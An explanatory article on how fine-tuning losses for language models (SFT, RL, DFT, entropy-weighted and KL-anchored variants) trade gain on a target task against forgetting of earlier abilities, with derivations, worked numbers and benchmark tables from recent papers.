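# Fitting Power and Locality of Change in Fine-Tuning Objectives

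## What is traded when a trained model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already been trained. A company might train a general language model on legal questions, or on the format of its own software tools, so that it handles those better. The same model may then do worse at mathematics, or answer harmful requests that it used to decline, although the new data contained neither. The size of these side effects depends on the data, the size of each training step, and the fine-tuning objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Many researchers suspect that an objective that pushes the model less strongly to fit the new data will preserve more of its earlier behaviour. This is plausible but harder to test than it looks, because a method will also preserve that behaviour if it fails to learn the new task.

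### From next-token prediction to fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", where the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Everything the model does, including arithmetic and refusing requests, comes from such distributions, and they all depend on one shared set of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Large models have billions of parameters, and none are reserved by design for particular subjects or behaviors, such as chemistry or politeness.

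Developers first set a model's parameters by pretraining it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model knows a great deal but follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied that the small dog crossed the road. Post-training corrects this, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning towards answers people rate higher, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. All of these are fine-tuning in the broad sense, as is any further training a customer does on the finished model. Many experiments on forgetting start from a post-trained model, which can lose safety behaviour as well as knowledge.

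Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer made up of the tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{SFT loss} = -\log p(w_1 \mid x) - \log p(w_2 \mid x, w_1) - \dots - \log p(w_n \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token after the text to the right of the bar. At each position the computer looks up the probability that the model gave to the token which actually comes next in the example, and adds its negative logarithm to the total. A token with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, one with probability 0.5 costs 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 costs 4.6. Training then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the total, and a number called the learning rate sets the size of the nudge. The example answers usually come from people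 or from a stronger model, so they can contain text that the model in training would almost never have produced.

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without example answers. The model samples several answers to a prompt, a scorer marks them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum, or a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a loss which, for $k$ sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ to one prompt $x$, comes to

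$$\text{RL loss} = -\frac{1}{k}\Big(A_1 \log p(y_1 \mid x) + \dots + A_k \log p(y_k \mid x)\Big),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the whole answer and the advantage $A_i$ is its score relative to the other answers for the same prompt. In the simplest version one subtracts the average. If one answer in four is right and earns a score of 1, its advantage is 0.75 and each wrong answer gets −0.25, so the update pushes the wrong ones down. The logarithm is the same as in SFT. But the training answers are now on-policy data, sampled from the model as it currently stands, and some of them carry a negative weight.

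### An old problem

Researchers have studied how new training damages old learning since the late 1980s, when neural networks were tiny. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published the classic demonstration in 1989, and French (1999), *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports the figures. They trained a network on the 17 addition facts that involve a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 facts that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. In a 1959 experiment, by contrast, people who learned new partners for familiar nonsense syllables forgot the old pairs gradually.

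McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference, though "catastrophic forgetting" is now the more common name. They traced it to the shared parameters, which let a network generalise from one case to another but also cause an adjustment for 2 + 3 to disturb 1 + 3. The figures are a poor guide to modern systems, though. French also reports a 1993 result by McRae and Hetherington that, in highly structured domains, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain no longer suffered the interference. A language model is pretrained on a vast amount of data from a highly structured domain, so it should forget less abruptly than a network that had been trained on 17 sums.

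A broader name for the problem is the stability-plasticity dilemma. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, describe it as a continuum. A system with too much plasticity keeps losing what it has stored, and one with too much stability cannot learn anything new because its early learning has become entrenched. *The Embodied Brain of SOVEREIGN2* (Grossberg, 2019) notes that this dilemma was posed before anyone had described catastrophic forgetting, and treats it as a question of balancing fast learning with lasting memory. Most methods for fine-tuning language models are attempts to find a better balance, or to show that the tradeoff is less strict than it seems.

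### Gain, drop and the choice of a run

Two properties of an objective matter here. Its fitting power is how strongly it drives the model towards the training targets, judged by the improvement on the target task for a given amount of training. Its locality is how little the model's behaviour changes outside what the training was meant to change. Neither is directly visible, so experimenters measure accuracy before and after. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, give definitions that serve for most of this literature. With $\mathcal{A}(\pi, \mathcal{T})$ for the accuracy of model $\pi$ on task $\mathcal{T}$, $\pi_0$ for the original model and $\pi_T$ for the fine-tuned one,

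$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{A}(\pi_T, \mathcal{T}) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}), \qquad \text{drop} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\mathcal{A}(\pi_0, \mathcal{T}'_j) - \mathcal{A}(\pi_T, \mathcal{T}'_j)\right].$$

Gain is the rise in score on the target task, in percentage points. Drop, the usual measure of forgetting, is the average fall in score over $M$ other tasks. It is negative if those tasks improve on average.

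Suppose one run gains 20 points on the target task and loses 10 points of average accuracy on everything else, while another run on the same data gains 19 and loses 1. Ranking by gain alone would select the first run, which loses nine more points elsewhere for one extra point on the target task. Worse, if that run used SFT and were compared with a rival method that lost only 2 points, SFT would look prone to causing forgetting, even though a different SFT setting would have beaten the rival.

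In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, to choose the right software tool and fill in its arguments. One supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, finished 1.03 points behind another on the tool task but retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier capabilities. On a chemistry task, the SFT setting with the best balance gained 34.6 points on the task and dropped 1.4 points on earlier capabilities. Choosing by gain alone would have added 2.2 points to the gain and 7.1 points to the drop. On American bar exam questions, however, both ways of choosing led to the same SFT run, with a gain of 23.3 and a drop of 9.9, so better selection did not remove the trade-off there.

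A fairer way to compare methods is to train each with many settings and look at the Pareto frontier, the set of runs for which no other run has both more gain and less drop. Suppose a third invented run has a gain of 18 and a drop of 4. It is not on the frontier, because the run with a gain of 19 and a drop of 1 is better on both measures. That run and the one with a gain of 20 and a drop of 10 are both on the frontier, since neither is better than the other on both. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method and compared their frontiers. If one method's frontier shows less drop at every level of gain, that method preserves more, and not because it learned less. The comparison still depends on a decent search over each method's settings, because a method that gets more runs also has more chances of a lucky one.

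Choosing a run from the frontier requires a way to weigh gain against drop. Joshi and colleagues use the simplest, gain minus drop, which gives 10 for the first invented run and 18 for the second. They also try capping the drop at 2 or 3 points and taking the largest gain among the runs that remain. Both rules involve a judgement about value, and it is not obvious that a point of refusal is worth a point of chemistry.

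### What gets lost, and who does the marking

Drop is only as informative as the tasks used to measure it. Joshi and colleagues average it over nine categories: code, instruction following, factuality, general knowledge, commonsense reasoning, working out what a pronoun refers to, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and refusal of plainly harmful prompts. Scoring methods differ considerably between categories.

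Knowledge tests such as MMLU are multiple-choice, so the grader only compares letters. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs the model's program against test cases. IFEval tests instruction following with prompts whose constraints a program can verify. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a prompt for an essay on aluminium cans that must contain the words "waste", "material" and "meal" and have more than 30 sentences. The checker only looks for the words and counts the sentences, so a badly written essay can pass.

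Refusal behaviour, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests, is the hardest to score. The reply is free text, so a judge, usually another model, has to decide whether it counts as a refusal. A test with only harmful prompts also gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. Chen and colleagues still include two safety sets among their tasks, reasoning that fine-tuning often erodes safety, so safety tests are a sensitive way to detect forgetting.

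An average doesn't show how losses are distributed. An average drop of 10 points over nine categories could mean that every category fell by 10, or that refusals fell by 90 and nothing else changed, and those are very different models to release. The measured loss also depends on the mix of tests. In the experiments of Joshi and colleagues, most of the loss occurred on tests where the model had to write something (code, mathematics, instruction following and the two safety tests), while scores on tests with fixed answer options barely changed. A study that used only multiple-choice tests would have made SFT look fairly harmless.

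That pattern also leaves open whether the model has lost the knowledge at all. It may still hold the mathematics but have picked up a habit, such as answering with only an option letter, that spoils its written solutions. Researchers met the same ambiguity in the small networks of the 1980s. French describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg measured the time a network needed to relearn what it had apparently lost, and often found it very short. Later work found deeper forgetting. Most of the fine-tuning literature reports benchmark accuracy, which can't distinguish lost knowledge from a habit that hides it.

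### Distance between models, and a confusing name

Accuracy tests cover the tasks that somebody thought of. A more general way to ask how far fine-tuning has moved a model is to compare the probabilities themselves, and the standard tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

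It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because the average weights each outcome by its probability under the first distribution.

Suppose the original model, after some prompt, gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{fine-tuned}) = 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51,$$

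$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{fine-tuned} \,\|\, \text{original}) = 0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

The gap widens as the change becomes more extreme. If the fine-tuned model gives "no" a probability of only 0.001, the divergence is about 2.76 with the original model first and about 0.69 with the fine-tuned model first. With the original first, the divergence grows without limit as the fine-tuned model's probability for an answer the original gave approaches zero. With the fine-tuned model first, it can never exceed about 0.69 in this example, even if the probability of "no" falls to zero.

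KL divergence appears in both the SFT loss and the measurement of drift. If the example answers are samples from some target distribution, then, as Chen and colleagues and Lambert both show, the expected SFT loss equals KL(target || model) plus the entropy of the target. Training can't change that entropy, which is a property of the data, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising KL(target || model). Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift, or how far the model has moved from where it began, as KL(original || fine-tuned).

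Both quantities are called "forward KL". Chen and colleagues and Lambert use the term for KL(target || model). Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, use it for KL(original || fine-tuned), which they add to the loss as a penalty. The two can move in opposite directions. In the example above, let the target be the 0.9 and 0.1 that the model ends up with. Before training, KL(target || model) is 0.37 and KL(original || fine-tuned) is zero. After a perfect fit, the first is zero and the second is 0.51. A claim that a method "keeps forward KL low" could therefore mean that it fits the new data closely or that it hardly changes the model.

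The term "reverse KL" is also ambiguous. Lambert uses it both for KL(model || target), which RL with a KL penalty minimises, and for the penalty inside that objective, KL(model || reference), where the reference is usually the model at the start of RL. Writing out the two distributions in order every time is the only reliable way to avoid confusion. It also helps to check which prompts the average covers. Shenfeld and colleagues measure drift on prompts from the new task, whereas Marek and colleagues apply their penalty to text that represents the old training data, and a model can change a lot on one without changing on the other.

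### Why a gentler objective might preserve more

If an experiment finds that a less aggressive objective leaves a smaller drop, there are at least three possible explanations, and they have different consequences for choosing a method.

One possible explanation for less forgetting under a gentle objective is that the model learned less. As Joshi and colleagues note, a learning rate of zero gives no learning and no forgetting, and a very small one comes close to that. They chose tasks on which the original model had plenty of room to improve, because otherwise a method can seem to retain well merely by doing little. If learning less fully explains the reduced forgetting, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would provide the same benefit, and the gentle objective would show no advantage when runs with equal gains are compared. Learning less doesn't guarantee less forgetting, either. Marek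 and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, once by adjusting all its parameters and once with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The LoRA run learned less and forgot more.

A more interesting possibility is that the objective leads to a solution closer to the original model. Many different models can score equally well on a task because a correct answer can take many forms. SFT on someone else's answers pulls the model towards that person's wording and layout as well as the content. An objective that accepts any correct answer doesn't do this, so the model may learn the task with a smaller change to its behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that, among the solutions that earn a high reward, RL favours those with a small KL(original || fine-tuned) because it trains on the model's own samples. Such an advantage would still appear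 when methods are compared at equal gain, and it would not require access to old data.

The remaining explanation is that the objective itself specifies what to keep. Replay does this by mixing old data, or text that the original model generated, into the training. Other methods add a penalty for changing the model's outputs on old text, or for moving parameters that mattered to earlier tasks, as elastic weight consolidation does. Marek and colleagues write the general form as

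$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{downstream}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where the first term is the ordinary loss on the new data and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old. Strictly speaking this is not gentleness at all, since the pressure on the new data can stay at full strength, and in their experiments replay made a high learning rate usable with little forgetting. The protection extends only as far as the old behaviour that the replayed text represents, and it needs a model with room to spare. When they took a 6-million-parameter model that had already trained on 100 billion tokens of text and fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could not get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, and adjusting $\lambda$ only changed how much of one it gave up for the other.

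## How does a training loss decide how hard to push on each word?

Before a language model gives probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The parameters affect the loss only through these scores, so the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit shows how strongly the loss pushes that token's score up or down at a given position in the text.

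### The push on each token

Let $Q$ be the target distribution at one position. In SFT it gives probability 1 to the token in the example answer and 0 to everything else. The cross-entropy loss is $-\sum_k Q_k \log p_k$. Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the target probabilities sum to 1, this equals

$$L = -\sum_k Q_k z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_k$ is $-Q_k$. The derivative of the second is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the total, which is $p_k$ again. So

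$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k.$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the push on a token's logit is its target probability minus its current probability. In SFT, a training token with probability $p$ gets an upward push of $1-p$, and every other token gets a downward push equal to its own probability.

A training token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a push of 0.99, about ten times the 0.1 that a token with a probability of 0.9 gets. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) traces both the strength and the fragility of SFT to this difference. It lets a model pick up unfamiliar behaviour quickly, but it also pushes the model hardest towards errors and accidents of wording in the example answers.

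Pushes on the logits change the model through each parameter's gradient, which adds up the pushes from all the tokens in a batch, each multiplied by how much the parameter affects that logit. Two equal pushes can therefore disturb the rest of the model by different amounts. Common optimisers such as AdamW also rescale gradients by their recent size, so halving every push would change little, and a new loss mostly alters the emphasis on some tokens relative to others.

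### Reversing the emphasis

The simplest way to push less on surprising tokens is to multiply each token's loss by the token's probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, call this dynamic fine-tuning (DFT):

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\bar{p}\,\log p.$$

The bar means the computer treats the weight as a fixed number when it takes the derivative. The push becomes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 for the token with probability 0.01 and 0.09 for the one with probability 0.9. DFT therefore pushes about nine times harder on the likely token, whereas SFT pushes about ten times harder on the unlikely one.

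Without the bar, the loss would be $-p \log p$, which rises with $p$ as long as $p$ is below about 0.37, so training would make an unlikely training token even less likely.

Wu and colleagues derive the weight by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. Suppose the model sampled its own next token and earned a reward of 1 for matching the example. A token with probability 0.01 would turn up about once in 100 samples, so each match would have to count 100 times to produce the same average update as SFT. SFT therefore has a hidden weight of $1/p$, which they blame for overfitting to rare tokens, and multiplying by $p$ cancels it. This only partly resembles reinforcement learning, because the text before each token still comes from the example answer, not the model.

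### Any loss as a target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, turn the gradient formula around. Take any differentiable loss on a token, with derivative $g_k$ for logit $k$. Then

$$Q_k = p_k - g_k$$

is the target that would make ordinary cross-entropy produce exactly the same update. For many losses this works out as a mixture,

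$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\pi},$$

where $\delta_y$ puts all its probability on the training token $y$, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is some other distribution over the vocabulary. The designer of a loss has two choices to make: how far to trust the training token, which is $\gamma$, and where the remaining probability should go, which is $\tilde{\pi}$.

If a loss only multiplies $-\log p$ by a fixed weight between 0 and 1, then $\gamma$ is that weight and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the model's current distribution. Because the model already matches $\tilde{\pi}$, the second part of the mixture adds nothing to the gradient. For DFT, the target for the training token is $2p - p^2$, so a token with probability 0.01 gets a target of 0.0199, and a token with probability 0.9 gets a target of 0.99. SFT sets the target at 1 for both.

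The DFT target rises with the model's probability, so a single token trained on its own would still end up near 1, but it would take much longer. In an idealised vocabulary of two words, with small steps made directly on the logits, going from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 takes DFT about 19 times as many steps as SFT. Li, He and colleagues prove that a non-negative weight can shrink or enlarge the push towards the training token but can't reverse it. Reweighting changes how fast the model approaches the training data, which in a run of fixed length can determine whether it learns a token at all. Choosing a $\tilde{\pi}$ other than the model itself can change where the model ends up.

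### How far to trust the training token

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of losses with one adjustable number $a$:

$$L_a = \frac{1-p^a}{a}, \qquad \text{push} = p^a(1-p).$$

As $a$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary $-\log p$. At $a=1$ it is $1-p$, usually written as $-p$ because the constant makes no difference, and it has the same gradient as DFT. The push is largest where $p = a/(1+a)$, which is 0.5 for $a=1$ and about 0.91 for $a=10$. They call a loss prior-leaning if it mostly reinforces tokens the model already finds plausible, and prior-averse if it concentrates on unlikely ones. They also test a hard cutoff, which keeps $-\log p$ for tokens with probability of at least 0.2 and ignores the rest.

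Token-adaptive reweighting (TALR) weights each token by $e^{-\text{loss}/\tau}$. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this weight equals $p^{1/\tau}$, so the push has the same form as in the family above, with $a = 1/\tau$. In practice, TALR differs from that family in that it sets a new $\tau$ for each batch and never lets the weight fall below 0.01, so even a token to which the model gave almost no probability keeps a hundredth of its SFT push.

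By contrast, the older focal loss gives more weight to less likely tokens. Its weight is $(1-p)^m$, so with $m=2$ and the weight held fixed, the push is 0.97 on the token with probability 0.01 and 0.001 on the token with probability 0.9. Wu and colleagues attribute the contrast to changing concerns, since focal loss dates from when underfitting was the main worry, whereas large language models are more prone to memorising.

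A weight need not rise or fall steadily with $p$. TrimSFT, from Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, uses the gap $\Delta$ between the training token's logit and that of its strongest rival:

$$\text{weight} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta - 1.5)^2}{2 \times 0.8^2}\right).$$

The weight is largest when the training token is about four and a half times as likely as its rival. It falls off both for tokens the model already predicts with high probability and for tokens it gives low probability.

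In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT), Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set the weight on each training token from the entropy of the model's prediction, regardless of which token it is. Entropy is low when one token dominates the prediction and high when many are about equally likely. They compute it over the 20 most likely tokens and divide by $\ln 20$, its largest possible value, so the weight $\tilde{H}$ lies between 0 and 1.

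Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01 in two places. In the first, the model gives the remaining 0.99 to one other token, so the weight and the push are both about 0.02. In the second, the model spreads the 0.99 evenly over 19 other tokens, so the weight is 0.99 and the push is 0.98. Under DFT, the push would be 0.0099 in both places. Diao and colleagues call the first case a confident conflict. In their example, the training answer says "truncated icosahedron" where the model gave "ball" a high probability. They attribute forgetting mainly to such tokens, but that claim needs its own evidence.

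### Where the remaining probability goes

Label smoothing is the simplest loss that changes $\tilde{\pi}$. It takes a small share $\lambda$ of the target probability away from the training token and spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a token whose probability has reached 0.9 gets almost no further push. This curbs overconfidence, but the even spread gives nonsensical tokens as much target probability as good synonyms.

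A reference-anchored loss takes $\tilde{\pi}$ from the original model, so the remaining probability goes to tokens that model found plausible. The usual version adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{model})$ to the SFT loss. If the original model gave the training token a probability of $q$, the combined target for it is

$$\frac{1+\lambda q}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $q = 0.01$ this is 0.505, so the loss stops pushing upward at about one half, however long training lasts. The first step still pushes as hard as in SFT, because the model and the original are identical at that point and the penalty has no gradient. The penalty begins to oppose the push only as the model moves away from the original.

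The direction of the KL divergence also affects how strongly a penalty pulls the model back towards the reference. Zhang and colleagues test $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{reference})$, whose gradient on each logit includes a factor of the model's current probability for that token, so the pull fades for tokens that the model has nearly dropped. With $\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference} \,\|\, \text{model})$, the pull on such a token approaches $\lambda$ times its probability under the reference.

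Anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) combines the DFT weight with a penalty of $\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{model})$. Xie and colleagues calculate its trust as $p/(p+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, trust is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.9 but only 0.09 for a token with probability 0.01, so the original model supplies nearly the whole target for surprising tokens. *Minifinetuning* (2025) describes a method that starts from the original model's prediction and corrects it towards the training token by an amount that depends on the position. An anchor's strength can also depend on a token's place in the answer, as in a safety method that holds the first few tokens closest to the original model.

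LP-SFT, from Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, protects the alternatives without holding back the training token. At each position it takes the ten tokens that the original model found most likely and removes the training token if it is among them. Call the remaining set $A$. Both models' probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1 within $A$, giving $\hat{q}$ for the original and $\hat{p}$ for the model in training, and the loss is

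$$L_{\text{LP}} = -\log p + \mu \sum_{k \in A} \hat{q}_k \log \frac{\hat{q}_k}{\hat{p}_k}.$$

The second term adds $\mu(\hat{p}_k - \hat{q}_k)$ to the gradient for each token in $A$ and nothing for other tokens. The push on the training token is still $1-p$, as in SFT.

In one of the paper's examples, taken from a worked equation, the model gave "divide", "let" and "we" a probability of one third each, and the training text had "divide". LP-SFT lets the probability of "divide" rise towards 1, as long as "let" and "we" stay equally likely. If "divide" had remained in the protected set with $\mu = 1$, its probability would have settled at two thirds or less.

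The mixture formula doesn't cover every loss. For LP-SFT, $p_k - g_k$ gives a target of 1 for the training token and corrections to the alternatives that sum to zero, some of which are negative. GEM, a loss meant to keep a model's outputs diverse, subtracts a second cross-entropy term and also produces negative targets. Both losses still give usable gradients, but their $Q$ is not a probability distribution, so the phrase "the distribution the loss trains towards" isn't literally true of them.

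In the table, $p$ is the probability of the training token, a bar marks a weight that is held fixed, and $V$ is the vocabulary size.

| Loss | Formula for one token | Trust $\gamma$ | Source of the rest, $\tilde{\pi}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | $-\log p$ | 1 | none needed |
| DFT | $-\bar{p}\log p$ | $p$ | current model |
| Power family | $(1-p^a)/a$ | $p^a$ | current model |
| TALR | $-\bar{c}\log p$, with $c = \max(p^{1/\tau},\,0.01)$ | $c$ | current model |
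| Focal loss, weight held fixed | $-\overline{(1-p)^m}\log p$ | $(1-p)^m$ | current model |
| EAFT | $-\bar{H}\log p$, with $\bar{H}$ the fixed value of $\tilde{H}$ | $\tilde{H}$ | current model |
| Label smoothing | $-(1-\lambda)\log p - \frac{\lambda}{V}\sum_k \log p_k$ | $1-\lambda$ | all tokens equally |
| SFT with KL penalty | $-\log p + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \Vert \text{model})$ | $1/(1+\lambda)$ | original model |
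| ASFT | $-\bar{p}\log p + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{original} \Vert \text{model})$ | $p/(p+\lambda)$ | original model |
| LP-SFT | $-\log p + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat{q} \Vert \hat{p})$ | 1 | corrections that sum to zero |

### Unlikely because wrong, or because new

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, and one answer gives the refund period as 45 days where the model would have predicted 30. The 45 may be a typing error, or it may be a new policy that the training was meant to teach. In both cases the model gives "45" a probability of 0.01, so DFT pushes by 0.0099. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a low probability can mean either a doubtful label or a gap in the model's knowledge that the training was supposed to fill.

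Entropy can't distinguish the new policy from the typing error. EAFT suppresses both if the model was sure of 30, and neither if it was unsure. Diao and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method. EAFT hinders corrections of outdated facts and deliberate edits to a model's knowledge, and it preserves errors the model is confident about.

Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how much the choice of loss matters by varying how strong the model already was in the subject. On mathematics, the training tokens had an average probability of about 0.8 before fine-tuning. The $-p$ loss raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 20.2% to 36.5%, while the standard $-\log p$ loss raised it only to 22.7%. The hard cutoff at 0.2 did slightly better than $-p$, at 38.2%, so the unlikely tokens seem to have mostly hindered this model.

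They then trained models to read words drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters. The average probability of the training tokens was about 0.01, where the $-p$ loss barely pushes. Qwen2.5-7B got 35.2% of the puzzles exactly right with $-\log p$ and none with $-p$, which left its answers less similar to the correct ones than before training. Three other models barely learned the puzzles under either loss, so the exact-match contrast comes from one model. However, *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) also reports that $-p$ degrades severely where the model has little prior knowledge.

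Medical questions lie in between, with an average probability of about 0.5, and the evidence on them is less consistent. Li, Qiu and colleagues found little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, with 47.2% for $-\log p$ and 45.9% for $-p$. Xie and colleagues used the same training set and benchmarks and got 47.4% and 38.6%. Training settings presumably account for some of the gap between the two papers' results, which is larger than many of the differences between losses that these papers report.

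Xie and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, tries to escape the dilemma by using outside information. It keeps $\gamma = p$ but builds $\tilde{\pi}$ by blending the current model with a teacher, usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model. When the training token is unlikely, the target follows the teacher's predictions rather than the label. Target-SFT scored 47.7% in the medical test, level with SFT. On mathematics, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to 38.1%, compared with 32.9% for the probability-weighted loss and 16.7% for SFT. But a teacher helps only where its predictions are reliable, and a general-purpose teacher can't predict any better than the student whether the refund period is 30 days or 45.

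## Do losses that push less on surprising words forget less?

SFT pushes hardest on the training tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, so a loss that pushes less on those tokens should change the model less. Most papers that propose such a loss report results only on the target task. In the few that also measure other abilities, some of these losses preserve those abilities better than SFT for a similar gain on the target task. But DFT, the simplest of them, often improves the target task less than SFT and causes more forgetting.

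### When the model is confident and the label disagrees

Diao and colleagues, who developed the entropy-weighted loss EAFT, make the most direct case against surprising tokens. They compared a model's own sampled answers with answers from outside. In the model's own answers, nearly every token either had a high probability or fell at a point where many tokens were plausible. The outside answers also contained a cluster of "confident conflicts", where the model gave nearly all its probability to a different token. Many of these conflicts involved names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms, or noise in the data.

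In a pilot experiment, ignoring the SFT loss on tokens that ranked in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability nearly eliminated forgetting on the general benchmarks. A cruder mask ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct then scored 65.6% on mathematics, compared with 69.4% after ordinary SFT and 68.3% before any training. EAFT therefore reduces the weight on low-entropy tokens instead of ignoring them.

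For the main experiment, they trained three models on 19,000 correct mathematics answers from a much larger Qwen model. One rival method, FLOW, gives more weight to whole examples that the original model already predicts well. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues proposed it in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025). In each cell of the table, the first number is the average on mathematics (two years of the American competition AIME and the easier GSM8K). The second is the average on MMLU, IFEval and CLUEWSC, a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

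| Method | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.3 / 81.1 | 43.8 / 84.8 | 34.5 / 76.6 |
| SFT | 69.4 / 76.5 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 69.0 / 79.6 | 53.6 / 80.9 | 36.7 / 70.5 |
| FLOW | 69.2 / 79.1 | 65.4 / 82.4 | 40.4 / 71.4 |
| DFT | 63.5 / 78.1 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 36.4 / 68.2 |
| TALR | 64.4 / 76.2 | 59.5 / 79.9 | 40.0 / 71.5 |
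| EAFT | 69.3 / 80.1 | 65.5 / 83.7 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

EAFT kept the highest general score on all three models and stayed within a point of SFT on mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter model is the most informative because it had a lot to learn. On that model, EAFT gained 21.7 points in mathematics and lost 1.1 in general score, while SFT gained 22.7 and lost 3.2. EAFT's gain minus its loss is about one point higher than SFT's.

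The Qwen3-4B results look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. SFT gained only 1.1 points in mathematics, about as much as solving one more AIME problem would add to the average. Most of its forgetting was on CLUEWSC, where its score fell by 10.7 points, compared with 0.6 on MMLU.

Diao and colleagues repeated the comparison of SFT and EAFT on two other subjects. On medical questions, both methods gained about one point, while the general score fell by 4.8 points with SFT and 1.6 with EAFT. On tool use, SFT gained 0.9 points and EAFT gained 0.3, while the general score fell by 6.3 points with SFT and 3.6 with EAFT, so EAFT forgot less but also learned less.

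These results support only the claim that EAFT forgets less than SFT, at a similar gain, when both fine-tune an instruction-tuned model at the same learning rate. Diao and colleagues ran every method at a learning rate of 0.00001 for ten passes through the data, and did not test whether SFT at a lower rate would have done as well. They also chose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same benchmarks they reported.

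Their explanation is less well supported than their scores. The pilot has no control run that masks an equal number of other tokens. They also argue that conflicts produce very large gradients and uncertain positions much smaller ones, but the gradient formula accounts for only part of that difference. The upward push on an unlikely training token is the same whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one other token or spread over 19. Only the downward pushes on the other tokens differ, and the whole gradient on the logits is about 1.4 times as long when the probability is concentrated on one token.

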